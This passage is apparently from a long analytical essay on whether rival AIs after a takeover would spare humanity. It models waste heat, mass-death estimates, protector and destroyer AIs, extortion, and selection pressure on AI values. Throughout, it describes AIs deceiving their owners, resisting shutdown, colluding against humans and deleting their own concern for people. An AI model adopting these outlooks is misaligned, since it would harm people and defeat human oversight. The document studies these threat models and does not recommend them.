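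A kind AI might be able to prevent this without stopping its industry, by putting a shade in space. Blocking about 8 percent of the sunlight would cancel 20 watts per square metre, and a shade of that size weighing a gram per square metre would have a mass of about ten million tonnes. That is about half a percent of the 1.9 billion tonnes of steel the world makes each year, but far more than rockets now put into space. Waste heat would grow with every doubling, though, and after three and a half more doublings the shade would have to block all the sunlight. Crops would fail well before then. A shade could still give the AI time to move its industry off Earth, if it started early enough.

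Burning fossil fuels might be a bigger temptation at first. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an automated economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years than one to double. If one AI doubled every two years and its rival every year, the cleaner AI would be half its rival's size after two years and a quarter after four, a much larger handicap than a month's delay. But the damage from carbon dioxide takes time to build up. If emissions started at today's 40 billion tonnes a year and doubled annually, five years of emissions would add about 0.8 degrees Celsius of warming and eight years about 6.6 degrees. A kind AI could therefore burn as much as its rival for several years and then switch, if it had a cheap alternative by then.

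An AI that spared humanity might also fall behind by feeding people. Agriculture is about 4 percent of the world's output, so an AI that owned half the economy and fed everyone might spend 8 percent of its resources on food at the start. That share would shrink each time its economy doubled, since people wouldn't eat more, but the AI would never regain the relative size it had lost. With *m* at 10, its chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent.

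A race could produce these side effects even if every AI were loyal to some human. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* describes AIs that compete on behalf of the people they serve and give them whatever surplus they produce. Hard competition, it notes, could still cause extinction early on if it boiled the oceans and people didn't take precautions. An AI that served a particular group would have a much stronger reason to protect people than a slightly kind AI would, but it would face the same rivals, and losing might be worse for its group than a damaged climate.

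People would probably resist this. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks it unlikely that industry would kill most of humanity by accident, because humans who expected the oceans to boil would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. If he is right, a race that damages the environment would turn into the other kind of conflict on Christiano's list, between a still vulnerable AI and humans who can hurt it. An AI already at war with its equals would be especially unwilling to tolerate a second enemy.

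### If one AI wins quickly

Soares did not "particularly expect drawn-out resource fights", because he suspected that one AI would soon gain a decisive advantage. A quick victory would shorten the period in which AIs have to hurry. If one AI disabled its rivals before industry had doubled five times, waste heat would still be about a sixteenth of the 20 watts per square metre that would make Earth dangerously hot. After that, sparing humans would delay only the winner's own plans, and a tiny amount of kindness would be enough for it to accept the delay.

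How long a kind AI could delay and still win depends on its lead over its rival as well as the length of the fight. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a leader that is 90 days ahead of a rival whose defence takes 10 days has to complete its attack in less than 100 days. If the attack takes two weeks, the leader can wait 85 days for the sake of humans and still win, but if it takes 97 days, the leader can't wait even three. An AI with the easy victory Soares expects would be like the leader with the two-week attack, able to delay for a long time before the fight as well as after it.

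This weakens the objection from rivalry, but it doesn't make Soares more hopeful, because he expects the winner not to care about humans in a way that would lead it to keep them alive. Christiano thinks people might die even if several of the AIs do care about them. Someone who agrees with Soares about the speed of victory and with Christiano about slight kindness has more reason for hope than either of them.

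Another commenter in the same discussion expected AIs to take some time, but less than six months, to go from doing all human cognitive work to superintelligence. He put the chance that several rival groups of AIs would remain at the end at no more than 80 percent. He expected these rivals to work together to disempower humans, much as European colonial powers conquered other peoples while constantly fighting one another. Colonized people weren't always exterminated, but rivalry among their conquerors didn't usually protect them. He also imagined that the AIs would eventually negotiate a peace, but a peace that came after the worst of the build-out would be too late for many humans.

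### Greenblatt's estimates of mass death

Greenblatt has published several estimates of what would happen to people after a takeover, and they have gone both up and down. In 2023, replying to a post by Soares, he gave a 50 percent chance that the AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people, and said that in two thirds of those cases they would kill everyone. Asked why the figure was so high, he said his estimate that day was closer to a third. One reason he gave was that a war might plausibly be that deadly. He also thought AIs might not consider rewards from distant civilizations until it was too late, and that those civilizations might see nothing special in the humans who happened to be alive now.

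He later edited the comment to say that mass death and extinction were notably less likely than he had thought. His new figures were a 40 percent chance that AIs would kill more than half of all people and a 20 percent chance that they would kill more than 99 percent. In the same edits, he went from calling it unlikely that a conflict between AIs and humans would kill nearly everyone to calling it unclear.

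In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he wrote in 2025, Greenblatt estimated that about half of all people alive would die on average after a takeover and that the chance of literal extinction was about 25 percent. He divided the deaths among three causes:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
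| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people on average, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | 5% |
| AIs that want to kill people or remake them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

In the first row, rivalry is one of three reasons that a small motivation to keep humans alive might fail, along with impatience and never getting around to such a minor goal. In Greenblatt's account, an uncoordinated industrial race would cause this failure only if each AI lost a substantial part of its resources by protecting people. He lowered his estimate of the chance of such failures from 20 to 15 percent because some AIs might care about humans much more. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motivation at 85 percent, so the three failures together add at most about 13 percentage points to the risk. An uncoordinated race accounts for only part of that, so in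 these estimates rivalry causes fewer deaths from industry than complete indifference does.

He gave a 30 percent chance that AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping humans alive. Such AIs are the most likely to accept some delay in a race, but the calculation above suggests that an AI willing to give up a thousandth would accept only about a day's delay if the winner took everything. It would accept a much longer delay if the loser kept part of its territory or if other AIs slowed down too.

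Greenblatt argued that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing people on a large scale, for example with a pandemic. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted that the number of AIs mattered much. He thought nearly any AI that wasn't overwhelmingly powerful would gain by wiping out humanity as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt replied that even if one AI had no use for mass killing, another might. He also thought that killing people could backfire by provoking a stronger response, and that an AI might do better to build up its control slowly. As evidence he pointed to coups, many of which are surprisingly bloodless, though the commenter objected that coup leaders need people to rule and AIs don't.

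Greenblatt later raised his figure for mass death from industry to 35 percent, and in the same comment he put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent. Much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction, such as whether people survive if an AI scans their brains without asking. As separate reasons for hope, he gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough about humans for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them, and a 75 percent chance that trade with other civilizations would lead them to spend that much if they cared about such trade.

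Levin doubts that so many outcomes would fall between survival and extinction. He compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives a 29 percent chance that AI causes outright extinction or leaves a tiny remnant of humans in something like a zoo, and only an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people. By his figures, an AI takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average, compared with 50 percent in Greenblatt's 2025 estimate.

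## Leaving humans alone compared with protecting them from other AIs

Most estimates of how little it would take to spare humanity cover only what an AI gives up by not killing people itself. If there are several AIs, the others must also spare people, and an AI that wants humans to live may have to make sure the others do. To spare people itself, an AI might only have to leave a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth, or accept a few weeks' delay, but protecting them from other AIs might require paying every rival or fighting a war.

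One AI's restraint delays dangerous overheating only slightly if its rivals keep expanding. Suppose ten equal AIs are doubling their industry on Earth every month, and one stops expanding for good to avoid overheating the planet. The other nine reach the dangerous level of 20 watts of waste heat per square metre only 4.6 days later than all ten would have. If nine stop, the last one reaches it 3.3 months late. Greenblatt writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that some AIs might not want fast industrial expansion at all, perhaps because they dislike change. He expects it to happen anyway if a few powerful AIs want it, unless the others coordinate or fight them.

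A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* described a motive that would lead an AI to leave humans alone but not to protect them. He thinks AIs trained on human culture may come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would see no reason to create humans if there weren't any, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who already exist, even if they ended up with only a small virtual world. That would be enough to save humanity if this AI ruled alone. If it had rivals, one of them could still boil the oceans while this AI respected everybody's boundaries.

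### A model of protectors and destroyers

Suppose there are *n* AIs. Each has a probability *p* of being a protector, which would defend humans against other AIs, and a probability *q* of being a destroyer, which would kill them on purpose or through its industry. The rest are bystanders. If each AI's type is independent of the others', the chance of at least one protector is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

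and the chance that there is no destroyer is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

With ten AIs and *p* and *q* both at 0.1, there is a 65 percent chance of at least one destroyer and a 35 percent chance of none. If destroyers always beat protectors, humans survive only when there are no destroyers. If protectors always beat destroyers, humans die only when there is a destroyer and no protector.

| Number of AIs | At least one protector | No destroyer (survival if destroyers always win) | Survival if protectors always win |
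|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% | 78% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 76% |
| 30 | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.003% | Over 99.9% |

In this example, ten AIs are more dangerous than one even if protectors always win, because there is often a destroyer and no protector. The chance of survival is lowest, at 73 percent, with six or seven AIs, and it takes at least 22 AIs for the chance to be higher than with one.

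In practice neither side would always win. If protectors win with probability *d* when both types are present, humans survive among ten AIs with probability 0.35 + 0.41*d*. As the number of AIs grows, this probability approaches *d*, because a large group almost certainly contains both types. With a single AI, humans survive with probability 1 − *q*, so a large group is safer than one AI if *d* is greater than 1 − *q*.

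With *q* at 0.1, protectors would have to win more than nine times out of ten. But almost everyone in this debate thinks an indifferent AI would kill people through its industry, so it would count as a destroyer, and very few AIs would be bystanders. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.1, a single AI spares humans 10 percent of the time. Ten AIs spare them more often than that if protectors win at least 16 percent of their conflicts. People who expect the typical AI to be deadly therefore have more reason to hope for many AIs rather than one than people who expect it to be harmless.

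The value of *d* depends on whether conflict is defence-dominant. The best argument that it is concerns galaxies millions of light-years apart, and Earth is much harder to defend. The asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs released between 10²³ and 10²⁴ joules, and an AI with a tenth of the Sun's output would collect that much energy within a thirtieth of a second. A protector might hold its own territory easily and still be unable to keep Earth habitable. Carlsmith's remark about frail humans as a unique vulnerability applies here, because an AI without humans to protect can put its factories wherever they are safest and survive losing some of them.

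### When the AIs are not independent

The model assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others', but developers use similar methods and data, and many AIs might be copies of a few models. If ten AIs came from two models and shared those models' values, they would count as only two independent AIs. The chance of a protector would fall from 65 to 19 percent, and the chance of no destroyer would rise from 35 to 81 percent.

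Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if there are lots of different AIs?* that making a thousand AIs doesn't help if all of them care about slightly different strange things. They accept that if one AI in ten were good, the good ones might strike a deal for humanity and perhaps secure a tenth of the universe. But they think developers are nowhere near able to hit such a narrow target 10 percent of the time. If each of a thousand AIs had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of protecting humanity, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would. So for a large number of AIs not to help, either each AI's chance must be far smaller than that, or the AIs must fail together for the same reason.

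The AIs could also act together. Carl Shulman, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, points out that many safety schemes rely on one AI to police the others, which doesn't work if all of them want to take over and see a chance to coordinate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes a similar argument against playing AIs with different goals off against one another. Coordination could go badly for humans even if the AIs aren't hostile. In the discussion of Soares's post, a commenter imagined AIs that divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another replied that AIs could trade with humans too, particularly if humans had AI tools of their own, and that nobody had shown why AIs would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. A single AI at the negotiations that wanted to protect humans would be enough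 to stop the others from forgetting them.

Wu expected rivalry among AIs to help humanity. He thought each AI might deal with its rivals before attacking humans, who could use the time to rebuild some of their strength in secret. This might delay an attack, but humans who became strong enough to matter would again be worth attacking, and an AI in the middle of a war would be unlikely to tolerate them.

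Counting AIs also ignores differences in their strength. If the only protector is the weakest of the ten, its presence may change nothing. Whether an AI is a destroyer may depend on how many rivals it has, because an AI that would spare humans if it were alone may not spare them in a race. If so, *q* rises with *n*, and having many AIs is more dangerous than the formula implies.

### Deterrence and guards

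A protector could deter an attack on Earth without being able to win a war over it, as long as the attacker would lose more than it gained. An AI with a large share of the solar system would gain very little from Earth. If ten AIs divided the Sun's output equally, one that seized all of Earth's sunlight would increase its energy supply by 4.5 parts in a billion. A protector could deter it by threatening to destroy a slightly larger fraction of the attacker's solar collectors. If the retaliation had only a 1 percent chance of working, the protector would have to threaten about half a millionth of them.

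Earth's rock and metal would be a bigger gain, since Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. But taking Mercury apart would use only about a seventh as much energy per tonne, so an AI that needed material should start there.

The argument is weakest on whether a slightly kind AI would carry out its threat to retaliate, since retaliating saves no one once Earth is gone. An AI that will spend only a billionth of its resources on humans would also need weapons that destroy several hundred times the resources spent on them. Such weapons may exist, because solar collectors are thin, enormous and easy to hit. But if destroying things takes so few resources, ruining Earth would also take few.

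Deterrence works worst against unintended harm. Suppose an AI pollutes Earth because clean factories would slow it down, not because it wants the half a billionth of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. The threat of losing a millionth of its solar collectors won't stop it, because pausing would set it back further against its rivals.

A protector could also post guards. The commenter who answered Soares by proposing several superintelligent guards per human added that they could also staff a human habitat or retirement home. The guards would need little energy for thinking if they thought as efficiently as a human brain, which runs on 20 watts according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*.

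This is persuasive for guards that only watch humans. Guards that have to keep out other AIs face opponents that are as clever as they are and have far more resources. An AI with a tenth of the Sun's output has about half a trillion times as much power as ten one-kilowatt guards for every person on Earth would use. The commenter assumed that the AIs already had impregnable security everywhere else, and that guarding humans would only mean making more copies of it. If the AIs' own property is that secure, protecting humans too would take almost no extra resources. Otherwise, the guards can do little more than raise the alarm.

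### Paying others to leave Earth alone

A caring AI could also make a deal with its rivals to protect humans. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* explains why parties with different values can both gain from a deal. In its example, animal welfarists want fewer suffering wild animals and deep ecologists want to preserve nature. If each side has an even chance of total victory, each can expect 50 percent of what it wants. If they agree to remove only the animals that the ecologists care about least, each might get 60 percent for certain. An indifferent AI and a caring one should find it much easier to agree over Earth, since the first barely wants the planet and the second might want it very much. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes this general kind of deal, between people who care about what is good and people who don't, as the most likely route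 to a mostly great future.

The reward for keeping humans alive could come from civilizations far outside the solar system. Greenblatt thinks a tiny fraction of them would be enough, provided they spent a fair share of their resources on it.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that rivalry could restrain AIs even if none of them cared about people. The paper models an AI that is too strong for humans to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything people produce, they move what they can to another AI's territory, so it may do better to skim, taking only as much as people will put up with. Suppose taking everything brings in 100 this year and 20 in each later year, once people have left, while skimming brings in 60 every year. The AI will skim if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

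The model depends on humans producing something that AIs want. Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at everything might still leave mining to them, to save its computing power for harder work. But people also take up land and energy, which the AI might use more productively itself. Soares has pointed out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Thompson's refuge is more promising if a neighbouring AI is benevolent. He lists benevolence among the reasons a rival might take less, and a benevolent AI might accept refugees who produced nothing.

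### Leaving the bill to others

Suppose several AIs care about humans, and any one of them could afford to protect them. Each would prefer that another did it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. If *m* AIs each value human survival at *v*, and protecting humans alone costs *c*, there is an equilibrium in which every AI volunteers with the same probability and none would gain by changing its mind. The chance that nobody volunteers is then

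(*c*/*v*)^(*m*/(*m* − 1)).

If the AIs that care about humans value human survival twice as much as what they would give up to protect it, the chance that they all hold back rises from 25 percent with two such AIs to 46 percent with ten. If they value it ten times as much, the chance is much smaller, rising from 1 percent to 8 percent.

AIs that can talk to one another could draw lots to decide which of them protects humans, or one could announce that it was taking the job. Each would still have a reason to understate how much it cared. Protecting humans may also require several AIs that care about them. An AI that controls a tenth of the Sun's output and gives up a billionth of its share can offer 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is less than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it would take five such AIs to cover all of it.

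### Humans as hostages

Anyone who values something can be threatened with its loss. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000. If Bob thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will press the button, he is better off paying. But if he refuses, Alice would lose $500 and gain nothing by pressing it, so he may doubt that she will.

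AIs might be able to remove that doubt by binding themselves to a course of action, perhaps with code that others can inspect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats. Ransomware, for example, works better if victims are sure that paying will restore their data. The paper adds that others can exploit an agent that inflexibly commits to cooperating. An AI known to protect humans unconditionally would be such an agent.

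An extortionist who threatens humans can get no more from an AI than the AI would give up to protect them. An AI that values humans at a billionth of its resources will never hand over more than a billionth, which is a poor reward for starting a fight. But a 30-day delay in a winner-takes-all race would make an AI lose nearly 3 percent of everything it could win, even under mild assumptions, and an AI that cared enough about humans to accept that loss could be worth threatening. If it owned a tenth of the Sun's output, 3 percent would be almost seven million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. So the AIs most likely to protect humans in a race also give their rivals the most reason to attack them.

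Greenblatt lists threats among the few reasons an AI would go out of its way to hurt people who had no power. The AI might be threatening someone who cared about them, or another party might be paying it to carry out a threat. He thinks the results would probably be worse than death. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the same concern about trade in general. Preventing threats may be hard, and if nobody can do it, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing.

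One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, a second concern that an agent adopts to draw threats away from the first. If Bob's AI agent cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on adverts attacking him, she can threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get what she wants, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in 101 scenarios in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Telling a model to treat the two threats alike worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, which had the fewest side effects, a model detects the harmless threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and then answers the translation in a fresh context, where nothing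 reveals that the real threat was harmless.

A kind AI could in principle care about some of its own spare collectors exactly as much as it cared about humans, so that a threatener could target the collectors instead. But the threatener would have to believe this, and would have to lose as much by carrying out one threat as the other. Even then, it would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the kind AI also became a little less willing to give in to threats against people. An AI that destroys Earth can also use the space afterwards, so it would lose less by carrying out the real threat than the harmless one.

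### Nine indifferent AIs and one that cares slightly

Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs. Nine don't care about humans at all, and one would spend a billionth of its resources on them. By the definitions above, there are nine destroyers and one would-be protector, which would have to protect humans without help.

If the AIs have already divided the Sun's output and humans are somehow still alive, the caring AI can't quite save the planet. Giving up its own part of Earth's sunlight and compensating the others for theirs would take 4.5 billionths of its income, which is more than its budget for humans. It could easily save the people, because shelters for all eight billion would use only about 0.2 percent of that budget. It would do better to place them deep in its own territory than to leave them on Earth, where nine neighbours could reach them. Extortion would be a minor problem at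 worst. A rival could extract at most a billionth of its income, but eight more could then try the same thing, so the caring AI should refuse demands from any rival that had no use for Earth in the first place.

During the build-out, when industry is still on Earth, the same AI can do almost nothing by itself. If it alone stops polluting, people gain less than five days. It can't fight nine equals or deter them from growing, but it might be able to compensate them for pausing. Suppose keeping Earth livable requires all ten AIs to pause for a month. Their relative positions wouldn't change, and each would lose about one and a half parts in a hundred billion of what it will eventually own. Compensating the other nine would take about 1.4 parts in ten billion of the caring AI's expected share of the universe, well within its billionth.

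The nine would have to be patient enough to give up a month of growth now for galaxies later, and they would have to trust the caring AI to hand those galaxies over. Each would also have to trust the other eight to stop. If one of them cheats and keeps growing while the rest stand still, it ends the month twice their size, and a billionth share would not make up for that.

If ten AIs, one of which cares about humans, fight until only one is left, the caring AI has a one in ten chance of winning. Humans would have the same odds with a single AI that had a one in ten chance of caring about them. In the other nine outcomes, they end up under the control of an AI that doesn't care about them. Having ten AIs improves humans' odds only if the caring one survives the fighting with enough resources to bargain, and humans survive it too.

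## Selection among successor AIs

The ten AIs in the last example kept the same values throughout. But powerful AIs would also build other AIs, and a successor might care about humans more than its maker did, less, or not at all. According to premise 2 of the objection from rivalry, AIs differ in how much they would spend on humans, and their successors inherit these differences. If spending on humans also slows an AI down, concern for humans could die out over the generations without any AI deciding to give it up.

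### When natural selection applies

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection in 1970. The members of a population have to differ, their offspring have to resemble them, and some kinds have to leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AIs will meet all three, because developers adapt them to many uses, build new versions from the code, data and designs of old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

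Meeting the conditions doesn't settle how strong selection is. An equation that George Price published in the same year as Lewontin's list separates selection from other causes of change. Let *z* be the share of its resources that an AI would spend on humans, *w* the number of successors it leaves, and Δ*z* the difference between its successors' average *z* and its own. If *W* and *Z* are the averages of *w* and *z* over all the AIs, then over one generation

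*W* × Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*).

The covariance, Cov, measures selection. It is negative if AIs that would spend more on humans leave fewer successors. The term with E, an average over all the AIs, measures inheritance. It is zero if every successor has exactly its maker's concern for humans, and negative if successors tend to care less. The equation follows from arithmetic alone. Adding up *z* over all the successors shows that *W* times the new average equals E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), and subtracting *W* × *Z* from both sides leaves the covariance and the inheritance term.

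Suppose that half of all AIs spend a billionth of their resources on humans, the other half spend nothing, and each leaves successors in proportion to the resources it keeps. Selection then lowers average spending on humans by half a billionth of its value each generation. If one in a million of the kind AIs' successors stops caring about humans by accident, those losses lower average spending by a millionth of its value each generation, 2,000 times as much as selection does. If one in a hundred stops caring each generation, 37 percent of the kind lineages will still care after 100 generations, and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

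Indifferent AIs might also build successors that care. In the discussion where Tyre stated the objection, one commenter pointed out that language models learn from human writing, and so start with roughly the range of kindness that people show on the internet and in books. If kind AIs produce indifferent successors 1 percent of the time, and indifferent AIs produce kind successors 0.1 percent of the time, about 9 percent of the population eventually ends up kind. For a concern this small, how AIs make other AIs matters far more than which of them leave the most successors.

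### Agents with costly pleasures

The idea that competition could remove everything except competitiveness predates the debate about sparing humanity. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two scenarios in which people copy their minds onto computers and compete for work. In the first, they hand over arithmetic, language and finally their personal decisions to specialized software, until no conscious mind is left. More efficient minds gradually replace those who prefer to do their own thinking. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but the winners are those who give up jokes, friendship and music for endless dull labour.

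Bostrom calls agents that keep such pleasures eudaemonic. A slightly kind AI is a eudaemonic agent with one such pleasure, keeping humans alive, which takes very few resources.

Like Tyre, Bostrom thinks that natural selection still acts on people but hasn't had time to catch up with modern life, because a human generation takes decades. It already favours some values, though. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, grew quickly because the average woman among them had nine children. Minds on computers could copy themselves immediately, and the copies would need no childhood. Bostrom thinks their population might double within days.

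Bostrom also distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might lose everything and die out, or they might keep what they have while their share of total resources shrinks. He regards both as disasters because of the opportunities lost, but the difference matters enormously for humans. A kind AI whose share fell from a half to a millionth of a growing total could still own far more than it takes to keep people alive. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold on to their property forever against stronger competitors, and if he is right, those with a shrinking share would eventually die out too.

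Some behaviour survives competition because it is a burden. A peacock's tail, for example, shows that the peacock is healthy enough to carry it. An AI that kept humans alive might likewise show possible partners that it had resources to spare, or that it kept its commitments to the weak. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that such displays will last. Many of them exist to attract mates, which AIs won't need, and an auditor who could inspect an AI directly could provide the same information using fewer resources. Displays can also be pure waste, as when chiefs of the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

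### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AIs

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it tends to spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He imagines careful companies telling their AIs never to break the law and careless ones telling theirs not to get caught. An AI with the looser instruction can do everything a law-abiding one can and more, so it will generally do better. For similar reasons, he expects selection to favour AIs that deceive their owners, gather influence and are hard to switch off. He thinks AIs that can edit their own code may end up with reproduction as their only goal, since any other goal would slow them down.

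Biologists explain most altruism in animals by kinship or by exchange of favours, and Hendrycks argues that neither will protect people. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper gives up, *b* is what the relative gains and *r* is how closely they are related. Between an AI and a human, *r* is about zero, and Hendrycks remarks that we are much closer relatives of cows. Exchange works only while people have something to offer in return.

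He adds that AIs could alter their code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so evolution that takes hundreds of thousands of years in biology would take hours. The speed depends heavily on the size of the handicap. Suppose two equally numerous kinds of AI share a fixed stock of computers and replace all their copies a thousand times an hour. If one kind leaves a thousandth fewer copies each time, its rival will be twice as numerous in about 42 minutes. If it leaves a billionth fewer, that will take about 79 years.

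The traits in Hendrycks's examples are probably large handicaps, because an AI that won't lie or break the law has to give up whole strategies. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect firm moral rules to disappear under intense competition, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a slight preference that rarely changes what an AI does.

### Breeding compared with blind selection

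The philosophers Boudry and Friederich objected in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked them. The traits that selection favors depend on who controls reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich count AIs as domesticated because humans decide which systems to build, copy and release. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that then competed.

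Boudry and Friederich also think that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, each individual inherits from one or two parents and changes are small and random. AI development is less Darwinian because developers borrow ideas from many earlier systems and make large changes on purpose. This doesn't guarantee safety, since an army that selected AIs for killing would get AIs that were good at killing, just as people have bred vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that there would be a grave danger if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money.

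An AI clever enough to know how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain how selfishness evolved. Selection could produce selfishness only if AIs became slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and reacting, and they know of no good argument that this will happen.

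*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, draws a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the goals and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. The three were more worried and, according to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be absolute. Steels was alarmed by how fast AIs might evolve, since they can pass on what they have learned and design improvements into their successors instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Boudry welcomed the paper in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but he thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than it suggests.

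Steels is alarmed by deliberate change, whereas Boudry and Friederich think it makes evolution less Darwinian. In Price's equation, deliberate changes are part of the inheritance term, which can shift a population much faster than selection can, and in either direction.

The objection from rivalry mostly concerns a time when humans have lost control and no longer select which AIs get made. Boudry and Friederich's more useful point for that time is that AIs able to plan their own successors wouldn't evolve blindly either. An AI that faintly wants humans to live can check its successors for the same wish. But an AI that needs successors to win a war may choose the more aggressive ones.

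### Selection for values or for patience

Greenblatt doubted that competition would remove a small concern for humans. He suggested that selection would ultimately favour only one trait, caring mostly about long-run power, and that an AI can have this trait while also caring a little about humans.

Tyre expanded on a point from an earlier footnote. He thought selection could act on an AI's values or on its rationality and patience, and that strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. An AI that enjoys building factories will build them. A patient AI that wants to protect humans will also build them, because it knows it has to win before it can protect anybody. An impatient AI with the same wish will spend resources on humans now and fall behind. Tyre expected AIs weak in both respects to lose.

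He guessed, without much confidence, that the earliest AIs would be short-sighted and inconsistent in roughly the ways people are. In that case, selection would act mostly on values at first and mostly on planning later. The fewer generations there were before AIs became patient strategists, the less selection would weaken their small concerns.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of the early AIs are kind but impatient, and that spending on humans makes them leave 1 percent fewer successors per generation. Kind AIs would make up 47.5 percent of the population after 10 generations, 27 percent after 100, and less than 1 percent after 500. If AIs learned patience after 10 generations, selection would hardly have reduced the share that are kind. They would need to learn it while they still cared about humans and while humans were still alive, since people need food and air during the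 competition.

Another commenter objected that long-run power is useless to anyone who doesn't survive the short run. He argued that people in human tribes often gain power by being unpleasant, but can do so only because tribes exist, and he thought tribes exist because there was strong pressure on people to be nice. Greenblatt answered that an AI that wanted long-run power could recognize this argument and look after its short-term survival too. He added that AIs would find it much easier to keep their values stable than people historically have.

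He also clarified that his original claim was only that selection wouldn't remove AIs that mostly care about long-run power, not that it would remove all others. He conceded that if the pressure went on forever, all the survivors would eventually have to act as if they wanted only long-run power, whatever their motives. His reply to Tyre therefore offers hope for humans only if the competition ends, or eases enough for the survivors to act on their other wishes.

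### Removing a concern on purpose

The arithmetic of weak selection applies if AIs lose their kindness slowly, as less kind lineages outgrow kinder ones. Several people in the discussion expected AIs to remove it deliberately. One thought that AIs would use most of their resources to compete with each other and would modify themselves to stop wasting resources. Another granted that removing a one-in-a-million penalty might take a great many mutations, but believed an AI convinced that only winning mattered could do it with very little thought.

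A kind AI wouldn't regard spending on humans as waste, however. By its own values, deleting its concern for them would lose something worth a billionth of its resources, so it has reason to delete the concern only if that would raise its expected winnings by more than a billionth. Postponing the spending gets most of the benefit without deletion, as Shulman's comparison of two races of space settlers showed. Deletion would help further only if the concern itself were a burden, for example because rivals might threaten humans to extort the AI, or because allies might not trust an AI with a known weakness.

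One commenter argued that leaving people alive would also complicate an AI's planning at every level, because the AI would lose convenient simplifications, and that the computing required would exceed any benefit. He thought the burden would be largest at the start, when humanity was largest relative to the AI. A billionth of an AI's thinking is only about one second every 32 years, and an AI could use even less by following a fixed rule, such as staying out of a certain region, instead of reconsidering humans in every plan. But a simple rule like that might not be enough while humans and the AI were crowded together on Earth.

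Selection might have effects even before one generation had passed. Bostrom thought that powers which foresaw losing because they spent resources on pleasure might cut back early, before more ruthless rivals overtook them.

An AI could also redefine its concern for humans, which might lead to the altered humans that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A commenter compared this to what people do to animals they love, such as making dogs prettier and more obedient. The equation's *z* might stay the same while the money went to creatures that people today wouldn't recognize.

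### Protecting a concern from change

Accidental loss of an AI's goals is the easiest kind to prevent. DNA copying makes about one mistake per 100,000 letters before correction and fewer than one per ten billion after it. Computers can do better by comparing spare copies, as Shulman's probes would. Bostrom adds that an AI could encrypt its control system so that almost any random change would destroy the copy instead of altering its goals.

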